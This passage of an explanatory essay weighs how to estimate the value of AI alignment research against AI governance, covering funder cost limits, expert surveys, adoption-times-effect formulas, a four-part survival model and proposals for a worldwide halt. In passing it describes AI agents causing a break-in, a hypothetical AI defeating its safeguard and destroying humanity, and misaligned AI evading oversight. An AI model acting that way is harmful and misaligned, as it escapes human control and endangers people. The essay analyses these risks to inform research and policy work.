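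NunoSempere also proposes limits for funders. He estimates the most anybody should pay by imagining a project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and reduces existential risk from 100% to zero. It would cost about $3 billion per basis point, and he would reject anything more expensive. The last-dollar figure of $20 billion and the megaproject at about $11 billion both exceed that limit.

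At the other end, he would fund enthusiastically at about $5.4 million per basis point of risk reduction. He gets this by dividing the $3–15 billion he thought funders had by a total risk of 7–30%. The result is what funders could afford to pay per basis point to eliminate the whole risk, and it doesn't show that any project can reduce risk at that price.

A newer economic model, in *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, estimates how much society should spend to reduce the risk. The average across its simulations is more than 8% of GDP, about twice the share that the United States spent on limiting COVID. In some of the simulations, the best amount is nothing, mainly because the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. The model also assumes how effective spending is, so the 8% can't replace the older tractability figures.

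### Whether a stated guess is better than a hidden one

Critics can fairly object that these calculations make guesses look like measurements. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* acknowledges that many of its inputs are guesses or considered judgements and its results depend on them. 80,000 Hours warns that an incomplete model can mislead people who would have done better with common sense. NunoSempere says that if you push such estimates far enough, "you yourself might not trust the estimates you have produced".

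A basis point of risk reduction can refer to the risk in one period or to the total risk over all time. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that people inflate the value of reducing existential risk by confusing the two, and by ignoring other dangers and how populations change. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in each of the next ten centuries. Its chance of surviving all ten is about 10.7%. Removing one basis point from this century's risk raises that chance by only about 0.13 of a basis point, so a project that did this could truthfully claim to have reduced risk by either amount.

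Funders can instead count observable outputs, such as research papers, policy meetings or researchers trained. This works for comparing two similar training programmes, but to compare a training programme with a policy campaign, a funder still has to guess how much each paper or meeting lowers the risk.

The defence of these figures is that funders make such guesses anyway. According to NunoSempere, grant evaluators usually rely on expert intuition and an unwritten standard, and the Long-Term Future Fund tends to spend about an hour on each grant. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* argues that an explicit model also helps people who disagree about AI talk to each other, because each can see which assumption the other would change.

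An error in NunoSempere's review supports this. He reports a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8–20 billion under Rethink Priorities' defaults, and converts it to $1.6–4 million per basis point. But 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the cost is $133–333 million per basis point, about 80 times more. Readers can find the mistake only because he wrote down both numbers instead of just saying the project was good value.

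That is a good reason to publish the inputs along with the result. A figure such as "$100 million per basis point" is easy to copy but hard to check without its inputs, as the history of Zhang's range suggests. Open Philanthropy (2025) published sample calculations for a trial of statins against tuberculosis, cheaper screening equipment, a charity fundraising group and better conditions for broiler chickens. None of the samples concerned AI, so outsiders could not use them to examine its reasoning about alignment.

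## Whether comparable estimates exist for AI governance

AI governance has no direct equivalent of the probability that alignment succeeds, because governments could adopt many different policies, such as a licensing law, a treaty or a worldwide ban, and any of them could take effect without preventing a catastrophe. Researchers have surveyed experts about such policies and described what a halt to AI development would require, but they have mostly rated the options instead of giving probabilities.

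### Surveys and grants

Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* is the governance survey most similar to the surveys of alignment researchers. In October and November 2022, the organisation sent it to 229 people it considered knowledgeable about the field, and 107 (47%) replied. Respondents said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are narrower than "reduce the risk of AI accidents" but broader than a single project. In global health, developing a cheaper malaria vaccine would be an intermediate goal.

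They also estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from AI and described their "theory of victory", the main plan by which humanity could get lasting good outcomes. These descriptions don't show how likely they think the plan is to work. Rethink Priorities shares a summary of the results on request, so outsiders can't check the answers as easily as they can check Bensinger's.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey on 50 practices for companies building AGI. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 replied, and they strongly supported outside audits, tests for dangerous capabilities and risk assessments before release. But their support doesn't show whether they expected companies to accept these practices, or how much they thought the practices would reduce the risk.

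*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) describes a later survey that comes closer to asking what each measure would achieve. In all four areas of risk, more than 60% of the experts agreed that the leading measures would help, but this doesn't show how much risk each measure would remove.

Funders' published reasons for governance grants can be just as hard to convert into a number. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, describes a $100,000 grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and communications work to defend the UK's position on AI safety. The charity argues that if the UK's safety institutions survive, other countries could copy them, and that rebuilding them would cost far more than defending them.

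Suppose, using invented numbers, that the grant raises the institutions' chance of survival by one percentage point. If they survive, there is a 10% chance that other countries copy them, and copying would remove ten basis points of existential risk. The grant then removes an expected 0.01 of a basis point, or 100 basis points per $1 billion. That matches the rate in Cook and Corlouer's model, but changing any of the three guesses tenfold would change the result tenfold.

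### The chance of adoption and the effect

A governance estimate needs the chance that a policy is adopted and the amount by which it would lower the risk:

Expected fall in risk = P(adopted) × (risk without the policy − risk with it)

Suppose a law requiring a licence to train the most powerful AI has a 20% chance of passing by 2030, and would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 18%. The expected reduction in risk is 0.2 × 2, or 0.4 percentage points. A campaign that raised the law's chance of passing to 25% would reduce the expected risk by another 0.1 percentage points.

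In 2030, anyone will be able to check whether the law passed, but not whether it lowered the risk by two points, because there will be no world without the law to compare. Estimating that reduction is at least as hard as estimating the odds for alignment itself, because a forecaster has to judge whether unlicensed systems would have been misaligned, whether inspectors would have noticed, and whether people could have recovered.

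Policies that are easier to adopt may also do less. These figures are invented:

| Policy | Chance of adoption | Fall in risk if adopted | Expected fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary outside audits | 80% | 0.1 points | 0.08 points |
| Licensing law | 20% | 2 points | 0.4 points |
| Worldwide halt | 2% | 15 points | 0.3 points |

Audits are 40 times as likely to be adopted as a halt but contribute about a quarter as much. Raising the chance of adoption by one percentage point would contribute 150 times as much for a halt as for audits, though that increase may also be much harder to achieve for a halt.

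The chance that a law passes and its effect on risk can't always be estimated separately. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful world has an 18% chance of passing the law and a 10% risk of catastrophe without it, while a careless world has a 2% chance and a 30% risk. If the law halves the risk in either world, multiplying the average chance of passage (10%) by the average reduction (ten percentage points) gives a one-point reduction. The correct figure is 0.6 points, because the law is more likely to pass in the careful world, where it removes less risk.

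Forecasting platforms are well suited to questions about whether a treaty or statute will be adopted, since adoption leaves a public record. The closest figure among the markets described earlier is Manifold's 7% for the world holding back powerful AI, but that figure is conditional on AGI turning out well. If traders also gave AGI an even chance of turning out well, the chance that the world holds AI back and gets a good outcome would be 3.5%. This excludes cases where the world holds AI back but the outcome is still bad.

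A platform could ask for the risk of catastrophe with and without a treaty, but the difference between the two forecasts wouldn't necessarily be the treaty's effect. Governments may be most willing to sign one when AI already looks very dangerous, which could make a useful treaty appear harmful.

The AI Futures Project comes closest to supplying both parts, for Plan A in its *AI 2040* scenario. The project gives the plan a 5–20% chance. Kokotajlo puts the risk of catastrophe at about 15% with the plan and thinks loss of control is more likely than not without it. If the risk from racing is 50%, Plan A lowers the risk by 35 percentage points, and multiplying that by the plan's chance gives an expected reduction of 1.75 to 7 points. This calculation treats loss of control as a catastrophe and assumes that racing is the only alternative. Greenblatt estimates takeover risk under different levels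 of political will, but not the probability of each level.

Alignment has a similar pair of factors:

P(a method is found and used) = P(found) × P(developers use it, given that it is found)

In the earlier example of 100 futures, researchers found a method in 60 and every developer used it in 50 of those, so the factors were 60% and 83%. The first factor depends on a scientific judgement about whether a method works on a superintelligence. Outsiders can more easily check the second, which depends on whether companies use the method.

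Governance can raise the second factor, so its value partly depends on technical success. A law that makes every developer use a safe method does ten times as much good when the chance of having such a method is 60% as when it is 6%. A ban on dangerous AI, by contrast, can help most when no safe method is expected soon.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, put a ban and technical safety into one calculation. The three philosophers describe four ways in which humanity could survive AI:

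- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** some powerful AI has destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable it.

They consider the next few thousand years. Destruction includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It excludes a future in which AI governs but leaves people considerable personal freedom, which many forecasters would count as a takeover. Their standard for alignment is also low. An AI that ignored humans and studied obscure mathematics would count as aligned, even if it never did anything its developers wanted.

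Humanity is destroyed only if all four protections fail:

P(doom) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(ban fails, given that) × P(alignment fails, given both) × P(oversight fails, given all three)

Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the formula with several imaginary people. Each percentage below is the chance that a protection works if the ones above it have failed.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Ban fan | Pessimist |
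|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Ban | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **P(doom)** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

None of the columns is the philosophers' own forecast, but they reject the strong optimist's figures and argue that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance would still need to be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to put the risk at 5% or less.

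They also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each of the four protections a 5–25% chance of working. They put the resulting risk at 24–81%, but the lower end should be about 32% (0.75⁴).

The table can also be used to compare work on a ban with work on alignment. For the alignment fan, raising the chance of a ban by ten percentage points lowers P(doom) by 2.7 points, while raising the chance of alignment by ten lowers it by 4.3. For the ban fan, the same increases lower it by 6.8 points for the ban and 6.0 for alignment. Ten points lower P(doom) more when they go to the project that is already more likely to succeed, because they remove a larger share of its remaining failures. But the formula doesn't include the cost of gaining ten points, so a funder can't use it alone to choose between the projects.

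### Why a ban would be difficult

A ban in this framework has to last thousands of years. Governments might permit today's systems and prohibit stronger ones, but the boundary would be vague. They could instead outlaw machine learning, or even programming languages. Enforcement might combine treaties, monitoring of the special chips used to train large models, and a taboo like the one against human cloning.

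Cappelen and colleagues see three main obstacles. Countries don't agree that AI threatens humanity's existence. Companies and governments have strong reasons to build it, and reversing course becomes harder as economies depend on it. Even if everyone accepted the danger, each developer would get the rewards of building it while the rest of the world shared the risk.

They suggest that leaders might overcome these obstacles through careful reflection, or that future AI systems might persuade people to stop. The third possibility is an accident, which would have to be serious, clearly caused by AI, and hard to blame on a fault that engineers could fix. The Hindenburg disaster helped end the airship industry, but cars kill more than a million people a year and remain legal. None of the precedents has restrained a technology for anywhere near a thousand years.

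This creates a conflict with technical safety. In one of their scenarios, a safeguard prevents an AI from destroying a small city in 2030, so nobody is alarmed enough to impose a ban. In 2040, a stronger system defeats the safeguard and destroys humanity. Suppose that, in the alignment fan's column, better oversight raises that protection from 40% to 50%. P(doom) falls by 3.6 points, but by only about 1.4 if fewer accidents also cut the chance of a ban from 20% to 10%.

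The philosophers propose "accident leveraging", which means preparing to turn an accident into a ban if one happens. They don't conclude that researchers should allow accidents, but they think this strategy may favour making companies liable for damage over requiring a licence before release, since licences prevent more accidents. That is a weak reason to prefer liability unless accidents are fairly likely to produce lasting bans, and their own examples leave this in doubt.

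### Objections to the four stories

Leonard Dung points out that Cappelen and colleagues left out a future in which aligned AIs restrain misaligned ones. Because their list of four stories may be incomplete, he treats their result as an upper bound on the risk. In a published reply to critics, they accept this in principle and are happy to add a fifth story, but they doubt that the omissions raise their estimate of the risk very much.

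A fifth story could matter more than they allow. If it had a 50% chance of working after the others failed, it would halve every figure in the bottom row. Yudkowsky's multiple-stage problem applies here too. Each added story makes doom look less likely, especially if forecasters forget that the earlier protections have already failed.

Rory Svarc objects that conflicting goals need not lead to destruction, since countries often have conflicting goals without wiping each other out. Cappelen and colleagues answer that countries deter one another because they have roughly comparable power, which might not be true of humans and superintelligent AI. They add that they meant only to lower the estimated probability that alignment succeeds, not to prove that it would fail.

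The philosophers Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that mass unemployment could lead to a ban even without an accident. They know of no good case in which unrest over automation led to a permanent ban, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. The Luddites, for example, failed to stop textile machinery. Unrest in Europe would also do little to change policy in the United States or China, which could then gain an economic lead.

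In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Kate Vredenburgh raises an objection about harm that builds up slowly, including a future in which people survive with permanently low well-being. No single advance may raise the risk enough to justify stopping it, even if the advances together are disastrous. The philosophers say their long time frame can include slow extinction, but concede that their definition of doom leaves out lasting misery.

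### Barnett and Scher's conditions for a halt

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, set out in more detail what a ban would need. They work on MIRI's technical governance team and favour a worldwide halt on dangerous AI, possibly lasting decades, until researchers have good reason to believe they can continue safely. They compare it with three other scenarios:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime or values |
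|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build an "off switch" and then halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| The US government races to build superintelligence | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own and have no probabilities attached. They describe the risk within each scenario, so they correspond to the effect of a policy rather than the chance of its adoption. Barnett and Scher assume that a halt is politically and technically feasible, and say that their plans would change if either assumption proved substantially wrong.

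They use "off switch" to mean the legal powers, institutions and technical tools needed to stop dangerous AI anywhere in the world. Countries would build it before they agreed to use it. They consider support from key decision-makers the hardest condition to meet, and wrote in 2025 that there was not enough political will for a halt. They argue that countries could still build the switch because it would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous AI.

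A halt would also depend on control of computing power. Large numbers of AI chips are easy to detect and count, and only a few companies make them. But if better algorithms let people build dangerous AI with fewer chips, or more countries learn to make their own chips, inspectors will have to monitor much more equipment. If powerful models have already spread widely, a halt may no longer be feasible.

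The order of events depends partly on how far ahead the United States is. With a large lead, it could pause alone for a while and use the time to negotiate, but if the lead is small, it would probably have to stop at the same time as China. An initial pause of months or years would give countries time to set up inspections, agree on responses to violations and prepare a longer moratorium.

Barnett and Scher cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as partial precedents. They acknowledge that AI is harder to restrict, because it will be extremely useful long before development has to stop and because the same chips have many harmless uses. They also call a halt an incomplete strategy. Even if a halt were perfectly enforced, technical research would still have to succeed in making AI safe before development could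 resume.

### What happened in 2026

The Hugging Face break-in partly tested the idea that accidents lead to bans. AI agents clearly caused it, but the damage was far smaller than in the disasters Cappelen and colleagues imagine, and a company could treat it as a fault in its safeguards. Pauses at OpenAI and calls for caution followed, but no ban.

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the companies are to regulate themselves. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

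The accord arguably bears out a forecast that leading American companies would accept outside auditors, but not a forecast that audits would be binding. It therefore raises the estimated chance of mild measures much more than that of a licensing law or a halt. It could even make a law less likely, if politicians decide that the companies have dealt with the problem. The signing also does not show how much the auditors will lower the risk.

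Four days earlier, the United States had announced a dialogue with China on superintelligence, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. This bears more directly on the AI Futures Project's July estimate for Plan A, because the plan depends on cooperation between the two countries. If such a dialogue were twice as likely in a world heading for Plan A as in one that isn't, it would raise a 10% estimate to about 18%. But Trump also promised never to "stifle" AI, which is evidence against Plan A. The top of the American government still lacks the political will that Barnett and Scher found lacking in 2025.

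### Whether the two kinds of work can be ranked

The evidence isn't sufficient to rank technical alignment research and AI governance by probability of success. Governance could rank first or last depending on the policy, and choosing a weaker policy would be enough to put it first. In the invented table above, voluntary audits have an 80% chance of adoption and a worldwide halt has a 2% chance, so an alignment estimate of 30% would fall between them.

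Comparing the chances of preventing a catastrophe would be fairer, but that requires knowing the effect of each policy, which no survey or platform has measured. The Summit attendees who ranked advocacy and policy above technical safety were answering a different question, about where more resources were needed. Their preference could be right even if most governance campaigns fail, because one successful campaign might affect every developer.
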